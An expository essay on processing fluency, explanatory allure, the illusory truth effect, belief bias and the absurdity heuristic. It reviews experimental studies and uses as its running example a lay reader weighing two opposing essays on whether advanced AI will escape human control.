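# Processing fluency, explanatory allure and illusions of understanding in judging arguments

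## How readers judge arguments they cannot check

*Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes in a piece of information. Psychologists study it because people tend to treat that ease as a sign that the information is true. *Explanatory allure* is the appeal an explanation gains from material that explains nothing, such as an irrelevant fact about the brain. An *illusion of understanding* is the belief that one understands something better than one does. All three concern the difference between how good an argument seems and how good it is, and they matter most to readers who cannot check the argument.

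A reader with no training in machine learning might read two essays on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale. One concludes that such systems will escape human control, and the other that they will not and that the fear rests on a confusion. Both are orderly, confident and full of references to technical work. The reader cannot rerun the experiments, does not know which results specialists dispute, and has perhaps an hour to spare, so her opinion will depend a good deal on how the essays are written.

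### Soundness, persuasion and what experiments measure

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose the first essay argues that any system more capable than humans will escape human control and that some company will build such a system, so some system will escape human control. The second argues that no system that depends on human-run power plants can escape human control and that every AI system will depend on them, so no AI system will escape. A patient lay reader can see that both arguments are valid. Their conclusions contradict each other, so at most one is sound. To find out which, if either, she would have to know whether the premises are true, which she cannot check.

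Essayists seldom argue this tightly. They mostly claim that something is likely, so a looser sense of "sound" is more useful for their arguments. An argument is sound in this sense if its premises are true and make the conclusion about as likely as the author claims. A *persuasive* argument convinces its readers. Persuasiveness depends on the audience as well as the argument, and an unsound argument can be very persuasive.

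Experiments on how people judge texts ask about at least four different things:

- *Satisfaction* is how good an explanation feels to the reader. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a paper on evaluating explanations of AI systems, defines it as how far users "feel that they understand" the system, and keeps it apart from the explanation's goodness, which independent researchers would rate against a checklist.
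- *Comprehensibility* is how well readers report being able to follow the text.
- *Convincingness* is how strong they judge the case to be.
- *Belief* is how probable they think the conclusion is, ideally measured before and after reading.

Understanding an argument, finding it convincing, changing one's mind and feeling satisfied do not always go together. A reader can follow an argument perfectly and reject it, or find it convincing and hardly change her mind because she was already sure of the opposite. She can also be satisfied by a passage she could not paraphrase. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which reviews work on explaining AI decisions to users, notes that the type of explanation users like best may not be the one that best supports accurate understanding.

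The difference between explanations and arguments also makes it harder to apply this research to essays on AI. An explanation tells the reader why an accepted fact holds, while an argument tries to establish that something is a fact. Many of the experiments on explanatory allure measure how satisfying people find explanations of accepted findings, whereas the two essays defend disputed forecasts. An ornament that makes an explanation more satisfying could plausibly also make an argument more convincing, but that claim needs its own evidence.

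### The sense of understanding

Philosophers use the term *sense of understanding* for what satisfaction ratings are meant to measure, the feeling that an explanation makes the facts fit together. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, J. D. Trout (2002) argued that both scientists and laypeople use this feeling as a cue that an explanation is correct, and that it is a poor cue. A *cue* is any surface feature or impression that a person uses to judge quality.

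Part of Trout's case is historical. Galen presumably felt that he understood melancholy when he attributed it to black bile, and Ptolemy thought it pointless to look for further causes of falling once he had placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Trout's later *Start Making Sense* adds that the theory that foul air causes disease gave people a sense of understanding for a time, just as germ theory does now. These examples show that the feeling of understanding does not guarantee truth, but they do not show how often it misleads, since nobody has counted how often it was right.

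Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases. One is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that one could have predicted it. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Three to six months later, 84 percent of them showed the bias. Trout argues that someone who explains a past event is in a similar position, because he knows the outcome and picks one explanation of how the events led to it when he could have picked others. This applies less directly to forecasts, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

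People are overconfident about both explanations and forecasts. Trout cites a study in which Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most common causes of death in the United States and the odds that their answers were correct. People who gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply being right about 99 percent of the time, were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time. Trout suspects that the feeling of having understood also leads people to stop looking for other explanations. He adds that people who believe a claim and people who deny it can both be overconfident, which fits the readers of the two essays.

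These figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Trout draws. He holds that the sense of understanding is not even positively correlated with the accuracy of an explanation. People in the study he cites were badly overconfident, but those who were surer were also more often right. The study also measured confidence in factual answers, not the feeling that follows a good explanation. Trout sees no reason to expect answers to "why" questions to behave differently. He may well be right, but this is an inference. *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience* offers another account of where the feeling comes from. It proposes that the conviction of being right after a sudden insight arises from a surprising gain in fluency when the solution appears.

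Trout concedes that people judge their own accuracy well when they have a good theory of the thing they are judging, and the best reply to him starts there. A mechanic who has diagnosed hundreds of engines, and found out each time whether the repair worked, has a fairly accurate model of engines. When an explanation of a rattle feels right to her, the feeling draws on that model, so it is some evidence that the explanation is correct. Trout mentions research in which a strict schedule of feedback eliminated overconfidence, though he thinks scientists rarely get such feedback.

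Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, draws a distinction that makes the reply more precise. *Subjective understanding* means grasping an account that fits with the rest of what one believes. *Objective understanding* also requires the account to be more or less correct. Grimm imagines a shaman in a coffee shop who sees a woman's knee knock a table and her cup spill, and who has good but misleading reasons to think he moved the cup by willing it. His explanation fits everything he believes. If the sense of understanding tracks this kind of fit, it guides people to the truth to the extent that their other beliefs about the subject are true, as the mechanic's are and the shaman's aren't. A newcomer to machine learning has few beliefs about it, and may have taken many of them from films, headlines or the last essay she read. Experts can judge the technical premises better, but no one has a record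 of past outcomes for checking forecasts about whether AI will end human control.

De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, accused Trout of dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge and defended a pragmatic conception of it. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had overlooked his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. Given that distinction, Trout objects to treating the feeling of understanding as evidence, and a reader can accept his point and still want to understand.

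In a footnote to *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen also raises a more practical objection to Trout's advice to ignore the feeling and rely on prediction and testing. Nguyen argues that this advice suits long-term projects like science, but otherwise fits only people with essentially unlimited resources. Everyone else has to decide when they have thought enough, and Nguyen offers as a plausible hypothesis that they use a sense of clarity as one of the signals. If clarity does end inquiry, anyone who can fake it can end other people's inquiries early without having to be accurate. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, similarly says that the experience of something seeming clear may in good cases give a person some initial justification for believing it, but can do damage in worse ones.

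### The crossed experiment

Experiments can test whether surface features mislead people. The standard one starts with an accepted finding, such as that people remember the first few items on a list better than those in the middle. A good explanation gives a cause, for example that people have had more time to rehearse the early items. A *circular explanation* only restates the finding, for example by saying that early items are easier to recall. The experimenters write both explanations with and without an *ornament*, a phrase or sentence that adds no explanatory content, and participants rate the four versions.

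The best-known example added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, recount that participants generally rated circular explanations below good ones, but also rated explanations with the neuroscience as more satisfying, with the largest increase for circular ones. Expert neuroscientists agreed that the neuroscience added nothing to the explanations, but Weisberg and her colleagues acknowledge the objection that it may have improved them in some way, in which case the higher ratings would not be a mistake.

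An ornament can harm a reader's judgment by raising *overall leniency* or by weakening *discrimination*. Overall leniency is how high the reader rates all arguments, good or bad, and discrimination is how much higher the reader rates good arguments than bad ones. The ratings in the table are invented and use a seven-point scale.

| Version | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Average (leniency) | Gap (discrimination) |
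|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ornament | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ornament raises leniency only | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ornament weakens discrimination only | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ornament does both | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The neuroscience result matches the pattern in the bottom row, but such numbers can mislead. If good explanations are already rated near the top of the scale, an ornament can't raise their ratings much, so it can appear to make readers worse at telling good explanations from bad ones even when it doesn't. Also, a one-point gap between good and bad explanations means much more if people's ratings vary by half a point than if they vary by three, so a proper measure divides the gap by the spread.

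Leniency reliably leaves the good explanation ahead only if both explanations carry the ornament. In the second row, a decorated circular explanation scores 4 against 5 for a plain good one, which is half the original gap, and an ornament that added more than two points would reverse the order. For the reader with two essays, equal polish should roughly cancel out, but much better writing on one side can distort the comparison.

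Results can also depend on whether each person rates both ornamented and plain texts (a *within-subject* design) or only one kind (a *between-subject* design). Someone who sees both kinds can compare them, so the ornament may stand out and earn a higher rating. It may also stand out enough for her to guess the study's purpose and discount the ornament. Someone who sees only ornamented texts may come to treat the ornament as normal and use the scale accordingly, which can hide a real shift in leniency in the averages. Between-subject comparisons also need more participants to detect an effect of the same size, because differences between people add noise. Neither design is right in general. Reading a single essay is closer to the between-subject case, and reading two side by side is closer to the within-subject one.

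### When a cue is worth using

Readers can still reasonably take style into account. How much weight a cue deserves depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often sound arguments show the cue divided by how often unsound ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of sound arguments are polished and 40 percent of unsound ones are, a ratio of 2. A reader who thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as not, and then sees that it is polished, should multiply her odds of 1 to 1 by 2. That gives odds of 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. Equivalently, out of 100 arguments, half of them sound, 40 sound ones and 20 unsound ones are polished, so 40 of the 60 polished arguments are sound.

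A lack of polish is also evidence. Of the 40 unpolished essays, 10 are sound, so an unpolished essay should lower the reader's confidence to 25 percent. How confident she ends up also depends on her initial confidence. If she had thought that only one argument in ten on the subject was sound, polish would raise her confidence from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

A reader can therefore use a cue such as polish without error, provided she has the right ratio of how common it is among sound arguments to how common it is among unsound ones. If 80 percent of both are polished, the ratio is 1, and polish gives her no reason to raise her confidence to 67 percent. If polish is more common among unsound arguments, because their authors have more to hide or better editors, the ratio falls below 1 and polish should lower her confidence. The ratio also varies between fields and changes over time, for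 instance once language models make polished prose easy to produce.

Readers can also go wrong by counting the same cue several times. Polish and technical vocabulary might each have a ratio of 2. If they occur independently among sound arguments and among unsound ones, the odds that an essay with both is sound are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the same writers always supply both, the second cue adds no information and the probability stays at 67 percent. The sense of understanding probably overlaps heavily with both cues, since clear prose helps produce it.

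The likelihood ratio also affects how to interpret the crossed experiment. The experiment attaches the ornament to good and circular explanations equally often, so the ratio is 1 by design. Participants who have learned elsewhere that technical detail tends to accompany competent work will look biased in the experiment, even if the habit serves them well in ordinary life. The extra boost to circular explanations is harder to excuse, because a reader who has noticed that an explanation is circular no longer needs a cue to its quality. To show that such a habit misleads people outside the laboratory, researchers would need to collect a large sample of real essays, determine by other means which are sound, and count how often sound and unsound essays contain the cue.

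## Processing fluency: ease of reading as a sign of truth

Polished text is easy to read, and that ease may be part of why it persuades. Psychologists test this by making a statement easier to take in (fluency) or harder (*disfluency*) without changing its meaning. Schwarz (2023) notes that ease makes things seem beautiful as well as true, even when the ease comes from something incidental.

### From ease to a judgment of truth

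A statement can be easy to process because the reader has seen it before, because it resembles things she has seen before, or because it rhymes or stands out clearly on the page. She notices the ease but usually not where it came from. When asked whether the statement is true, she takes the ease as a sign that it is. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, report that people seem unable to tell whether the ease comes from earlier exposure or from the look of the text, so any of these sources can make a statement seem true.

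The inference from ease to truth should fail when the reader sees another cause for the ease. The clearest example concerns recognition, which is closely related to fluency. When people guess which of two cities is larger, they tend to pick the one whose name they recognise. But they discount recognition when they know it comes from something other than size, as with Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident.

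The effect of ease also depends on what people expect. Whittlesea and Williams showed people real words, pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and later asked which items they had seen before. Real words were the easiest to process, but people falsely recognised new items most often when these were pronounceable nonwords. The proposed explanation is that people expect to read real words easily, but are surprised by the ease of reading HENSION and attribute it to familiarity. Similarly, Hansen and colleagues found that ease had an especially strong effect on judgments of truth when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones. If this carries over to essays, a lucid paragraph could gain more credit in a difficult essay than in one that was lucid throughout.

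People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. Unkelbach trained participants on statements whose truth they knew. For one group, the easily legible statements were all true and the hard-to-read ones all false, and for another group this was reversed. When both groups then judged unfamiliar statements, the second group called the hard-to-read ones true more often. The reversal also applied to ease that came from repetition, which was not part of the training. Unkelbach concluded that people normally trust ease because experience has taught them that easy statements tend to be true. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports an account based on what people learn from their surroundings, and counts against the simpler idea that ease makes everything seem better.

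### Legibility, rhyme and repetition

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some appeared on the white screen in highly visible red or blue, and others in moderately visible green, yellow or light blue. Participants called the moderately visible statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

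Since colour has no bearing on where a city is, Reber and Schwarz could conclude that ease affects judgments of truth even without repetition. The effect was small, though, at about 0.13 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much judgments vary, and researchers write such a standardised difference as *d* or, with a correction for small samples, *g*.)

Reber and Unkelbach describe a similar study of wording by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in which people judged aphorisms more likely to be true when they rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when they did not ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly"). The two versions make the same claim. However, aphorisms are loose generalisations, so participants who preferred the rhyme might have been responding partly to how well the point was put.

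Readers can find an explanation with jargon more satisfying even though it is harder to follow. This casts doubt on the prediction that, if credibility depends on ease of reading, writers should lose it when they replace plain words with needlessly long ones.

Repetition has a much larger literature. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In the classic 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues read participants forty statements, some true and some false, and asked them to rate the truth of each from 1 to 7. In a later session they read forty statements, twenty of them repeated from the first session. Participants rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true than the new ones.

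Some of this could be sensible use of memory, since a person who remembers hearing a claim before may reason that two sources agree. But the effect also appears when people don't recognise the statement. Begg and colleagues told participants that everything one speaker said was false, yet participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard. If they had remembered who made the statements, they should have judged them true less often than the new ones.

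Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, distinguish two ways of measuring the effect. Researchers can compare ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance, or compare ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test. Across 51 studies published up to 2006, the average effect was 0.39 by the first method and about 0.5 by the second.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, the effect size was 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one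 of a new statement about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

The correction is an estimate, but a large study supports the same conclusion. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) published *The Trajectory of Truth* as a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. They analysed 567 participants, tested immediately, a day, a week or a month after the first exposure. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and the effect appeared at all four delays.

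The effect varies considerably around the average. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia but only 0.17 for news headlines. They suggest this is because researchers had not chosen the headlines to be ambiguous and because the format may make readers warier. When participants had to judge truth at the first exposure, the effect was only 0.10 and not clearly different from zero. People who skim a claim therefore seem more susceptible to the effect than people who immediately ask whether it is true.

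### Whether knowing the answer helps

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, mixed statements that participants had the knowledge to judge with statements they didn't, and found that repetition made both kinds seem truer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer, so that someone who knows about the Pacific would not come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by hearing it again.

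They then compared two models of how people answer. In the *ease-first* model, a person who finds a statement easy may answer "true" straight away, and she searches her memory only if she has not answered this way. In the *knowledge-first* model, she searches her memory first and relies on ease only if she finds nothing. In both models, she guesses if neither ease nor memory gives her an answer. The data fitted the ease-first model better.

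An example with invented numbers shows how much the models' predictions can differ. Suppose a statement is false, and a reader who searches her memory has a 90 percent chance of finding the knowledge that refutes it. Suppose also that when ease can influence her answer, it leads her to say "true" 10 percent of the time for a new statement and 30 percent for a repeated one, and that when she guesses, she says "true" half the time.

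| Model | Answers "true" when new | Answers "true" when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Ease first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |

Under the knowledge-first model, ease can affect only the 10 percent of cases in which she finds nothing in memory.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect (2025)* reopened the question by repairing a flaw in the original knowledge-first model. Different combinations of that model's parameters produced identical predictions, so the data could not determine the parameters' values. The repaired model also allows for people recognising true statements as true more easily than false statements as false. It explained the earlier data about as well as its rival did. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish between the models, then favoured the knowledge-first model.

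So knowledge may protect people better than the 2015 title suggests. Earlier experiments still found, though, that repetition affected statements people could have judged for themselves. The dispute makes little difference to a newcomer reading about AI. If she has no chance of finding the answer in memory, both models, using the same invented numbers, predict that she will answer "true" to 55 percent of new statements and 65 percent of repeated ones.

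### Do hard-to-read fonts make people think?

If ease makes readers too trusting, difficulty might make them careful. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007) tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Forty Princeton students took the test. The half who read it in a normal font got 1.90 problems right on average, and the half who read it in a font that was hard to read got 2.45. The researchers proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

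*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The 3,657 people who read a normal font averaged 1.43 correct answers, and the 3,710 who read a hard-to-read font averaged 1.42. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with that font.

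They also found that the original result probably arose because the normal-font group happened to be unusually bad at one problem. All of the difference came from this problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the original difference would not have been significant.

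Defenders of the effect replied that a hard-to-read font can help only people who can solve the problems once they think. Meyer and colleagues thought this was reasonable and tested it in several ways. Yale undergraduates scored 2.16 with the normal font and 2.09 with the hard one. In two of the experiments, participants later learned that the tempting answers were wrong and could try again. The 2,145 who then solved all three problems had averaged 2.46 and 2.45 with the two fonts before the hint. Hard fonts did slow people down, from about 50 seconds to about 53, but they may have spent the extra time reading.

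The same 2007 paper claimed that hard-to-read fonts help people judge *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated published findings in many laboratories, retested this claim. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the effect was −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original. The confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.01, so even a small benefit is unlikely.

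There is better evidence that hard fonts help people remember what they read, though some memory studies have also failed to find a benefit. The results give no reason to think that presenting an argument awkwardly will make readers more critical of it. They also don't undermine the contrast and repetition studies, which tested whether ease makes a claim seem true, not whether difficulty improves reasoning.

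### When ease is good evidence

Experimenters usually repeat true and false statements equally often, so repetition, like the ornament in the crossed experiment, has a likelihood ratio of 1 by design. Reber and Unkelbach argue that outside the laboratory people are justified in relying on ease. Their argument concentrates on ease that comes from repetition, and it has four premises:

1. Meeting a statement repeatedly makes it easier to process.
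2. Repetition does this equally for true and false statements.
3. More than half of the statements a person has met are true.
4. A way of forming beliefs is justified if it produces right answers more often than chance.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an easy statement is true is

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)].

By premise 2, P(easy | true) equals P(easy | false), so P(true | easy) equals P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. By premise 3, this share is above one half, so someone who accepts easy statements will be right more often than not.

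People don't accept every statement that is easy to process. In one experiment, participants judged about 60 percent of repeated statements true. If 90 percent of the statements people encounter are true and they accept 60 percent regardless of truth, they are right 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

The evidence for premise 1 is strong. Premise 2 is a simplification, and Reber and Unkelbach point out that ease would be an even better cue of truth if false statements gained less of it than true ones because they clash with what the reader remembers. Other experiments complicate this, because although people find true sums easier to read than false ones, the ease depends on what they believe to be true rather than on what is true. A reader with mistaken beliefs may therefore find further mistakes easy to read.

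They support premise 3 by appealing to the norm that speakers say what they think is true and to the low error rates of reference works. One study found inaccuracies below 2 percent in both Wikipedia and a professional database on cancer. They add that a true statement of a fact should come up more often than any single false one, because errors vary. For example, people can invent many wrong heights for a pyramid, but it has only one correct height.

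Premise 4 is a weak condition, and meeting it does not make ease informative. Under premise 2, ease is equally common among the true and the false statements a person has met, so its likelihood ratio within that group is 1. Ease can, however, indicate that a statement belongs to the group. A reviewer's example, which Reber and Unkelbach print in a footnote, illustrates this. Suppose that only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, that a third of the true ones are easy, and that one in a thousand of the false ones is easy. An easy statement then has about a 25 percent chance of being true, up from 0.1 percent. Ease is very strong evidence in this example, but most easy statements are still false.

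Premise 3 is doubtful on a contested topic such as whether advanced AI systems will escape human control. If a reader has met each disputed claim and its denial equally often, no more than half of those statements are true and the argument fails. If she has met one side more often, whether the argument succeeds depends on which side is right. Suppose that 80 of the 100 disputed statements she has met come from one camp and 20 from the other, and that one camp is right throughout. Accepting 60 percent of easy statements makes her correct 56 percent of the time if the larger camp is right and 44 percent of the time if the smaller camp is right. She would therefore have to know which camp is right before she could know whether to trust ease.

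Premise 3 also has less support here. Sincere speakers say what they believe, but on this topic they believe opposite things. And when the only alternatives are a claim and its denial, repetitions of falsehoods aren't spread across many different false claims. The premise still holds for uncontroversial facts in the same essays, such as the date a company released a system, so a reader can reasonably rely on ease of reading when judging those.

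Reber and Unkelbach exclude marketing and political campaigns, in which people repeat false claims on purpose, and say the case is harder to make for popular opinions. Readers also do not seem to adjust to their surroundings automatically. Ye and colleagues found that the share of true statements in an experiment made no detectable difference to the effect, although their estimate was imprecise. Unkelbach's participants did adjust, but they could see which training statements were true, and a debate about the future provides no such feedback.

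### From single statements to arguments

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single sentences. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use sets of trivia statements, though some use consumer testimonials, opinions or false news stories. A participant whose truth rating for a claim about a city's location rises from 4 to 4.4 has nothing at stake and little to weigh the claim against, and the higher rating may not reflect a belief she would act on. The reader of an essay is given reasons and can notice when one of them is weak.

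The syllogism experiments are more relevant, but they test whether difficulty improves reasoning. Other studies test whether people can sense that an argument is valid without working it out. If valid arguments felt better, ease might be a useful sign of validity. Trippas and colleagues reported in 2016 that people like the conclusions of valid arguments more than those of invalid ones. *Are logical intuitions only make believe* points out that all the invalid conclusions in that study were also impossible given the premises and shared a pattern of surface features, so people may have been responding to the wording.

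How ease of reading affects belief in a longer argument remains an open question. Small increases in confidence in each premise could add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent premises and a reader gives each a probability of 70 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 17 percent. If fluent prose raised each premise to 75 percent, the conclusion would rise to about 24 percent. But readers may not combine probabilities this way, and clear prose also makes a faulty step easier to find. Experiments on isolated sentences cannot show whether fluency does more to raise belief in an argument or to expose its flaws.

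## Unfamiliar conclusions and the absurdity heuristic

The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds bizarre, and even an essay that is easy to read can reach such a conclusion. Of the two essays on AI risk, the one predicting that machines will escape human control has a far more bizarre-sounding conclusion than the reassuring one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes the heuristic as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it seems. An egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks are both unlike the eggs and machines people know, so both seem improbable. Yudkowsky is known for warning of AI catastrophe, so he has a stake in how readers treat strange claims.

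He grants that the heuristic usually works, since most objects do fall down and not up. In his account it becomes a bias in three situations:

- A person knows the underlying laws. Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should ignore how odd a rising object seems.
- A person has abstract evidence that ought to outweigh the impression. Yudkowsky's example is research that he takes to show no health benefit from extra medical spending at the margin, which people reject because medicine cures.
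- Surface patterns change over the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future over fifty years or so.

### Three reasons to reject a strange claim

A reader who calls a claim absurd may have any of these reasons:

- *A low prior.* A prior is the probability she gives a claim before hearing the new argument. If she has watched ten companies promise a revolutionary battery and fail, she has evidence against the eleventh.
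- *Conflict with well-tested knowledge.* A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy.
- *Unfamiliarity.* She has never met the claim, or anything like it.

Of her reasons for doubting the claim, only its unfamiliarity produces a fluency effect. The claim is hard to take in because nothing in her memory resembles it, and she treats that difficulty as a sign that it is false. Hearing it repeatedly would weaken this objection but should not change her views on batteries or perpetual motion.

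People find it hard to tell which of these reasons they are relying on. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes a man who dismisses evolution because he "knows" that monkeys can't turn into humans, when he may only mean that he has never seen it happen. Even well-tested knowledge can change. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as anyone knows, nothing in the twentieth century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850s version of the law, and that physicists revised it to count mass as a form of energy.

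The claim that machines could become more capable than people does not contradict any law as well tested as this one, so someone who calls the claim absurd must be relying on a low prior or on unfamiliarity.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A strange conclusion can also make the argument for it look worse. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students syllogisms, mostly inside short passages about current affairs. They told the students to assume everything they read was true and asked whether a conclusion followed.

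The premises of one problem were that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe, but not that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is obviously true. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each type of conclusion.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
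|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In three experiments by Evans and colleagues, students were right 27, 48 and 43 percent of the time when logic and belief conflicted, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Validity affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggested, as one explanation, that people accept agreeable conclusions without much thought and check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion.

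If so, strange conclusions would make people reason better. Later researchers questioned this, because a difference in percentages can come from leniency alone. In their model, each argument gives a person some impression of strength, and she calls it valid if that impression passes a threshold, which is lower for more lenient people. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used people's confidence ratings to separate leniency from the ability to discriminate valid arguments from invalid ones. In both experiments, people set a lower threshold for believable conclusions but discriminated equally well. The 1983 percentages don't fit this perfectly. Those from the third experiment imply discrimination of about 0.9 standard deviations for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. But that experiment had only 32 students, and pooling answers from people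 with different thresholds can distort the measure.

*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) also supports the leniency account. Participants saw two syllogisms together and had to say which was valid, so they could not be lenient to both, and the bias did not appear. The reader of the two AI essays, by contrast, can find both arguments good or both bad, and she is likely to apply a lower standard to the essay whose conclusion she already finds plausible.

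Wanting to get the answer right may not be enough to prevent this. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) found that people's political views affected their judgments of syllogisms about politics but not of nonpolitical ones, and that paying them for accuracy did not remove the effect.

The students in the 1983 experiments were wrong to consult their beliefs, because the researchers had told them to assume the premises. An essay's reader has no such instruction. If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises all being true. Suppose the reader gives the first essay's two premises probabilities of 60 and 50 percent and treats them as independent, which gives a 30 percent chance that both are true. If she gives the conclusion only 1 percent, her estimates are inconsistent. She can raise her estimate of the conclusion or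 lower her estimate of the premises, and logic doesn't determine which. Lowering her estimate of the premises is reasonable if the 1 percent comes from evidence, but not if it comes from the conclusion being unfamiliar.

*What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* similarly argues that logic and belief need not conflict if logic is extended to degrees of belief. In its experiment, people's inferences were consistent by this extended logic more often than expected by chance for most of the syllogisms, whether or not the premises were believable.

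### Repeating implausible claims

If unfamiliarity makes a claim seem less true, repeating the claim should make it seem truer, as it does for ordinary trivia. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repetition did not have this effect on entirely implausible statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square", but that a small degree of plausibility was enough to produce it.

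Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed in 2019 that repetition raises belief in all statements equally, but that true-or-false answers can hide the increase. Suppose repetition raises everyone's belief in a statement by a fifth of a standard deviation. If half of people call the statement true at first, 58 percent will after repetition. If only 2 percent call it true at first, the same shift raises that to about 3 percent, a change an experiment could easily miss. Their data showed an effect for moderately plausible statements and none at the extremes, as this account predicts.

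Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a finer scale and more repetition to look for the hidden increase. They showed 232 people eight very implausible statements five times each and asked how interesting the statements were. The same people then rated the truth of these statements and eight new ones from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. People still thought the statements were almost certainly false.

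About 53 percent of the participants rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, 28 percent rated them as less true, and 19 percent showed no difference. Lacassagne and colleagues report that the average difference in the group that rated them as less true was significantly below zero, but it had to be negative because they selected that group for its negative scores. Some of these people may have taken repetition as a sign of falsehood, and others may have had negative scores by chance.

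Five exposures shifted judgments of a blatant falsehood by about two points out of 100. Few readers think an AI catastrophe is as impossible as a square Earth, so if the 2019 account is right, repetition could change more of their judgments about it.

### The science-fiction objection

People often say that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction, and the campaign group ControlAI has an entry for this reaction in its advice, *Handling Common Reactions*. People could say this because the idea is unfamiliar. But most have seen films about rogue machines, so they may know the idea from fiction and still find it strange as a forecast.

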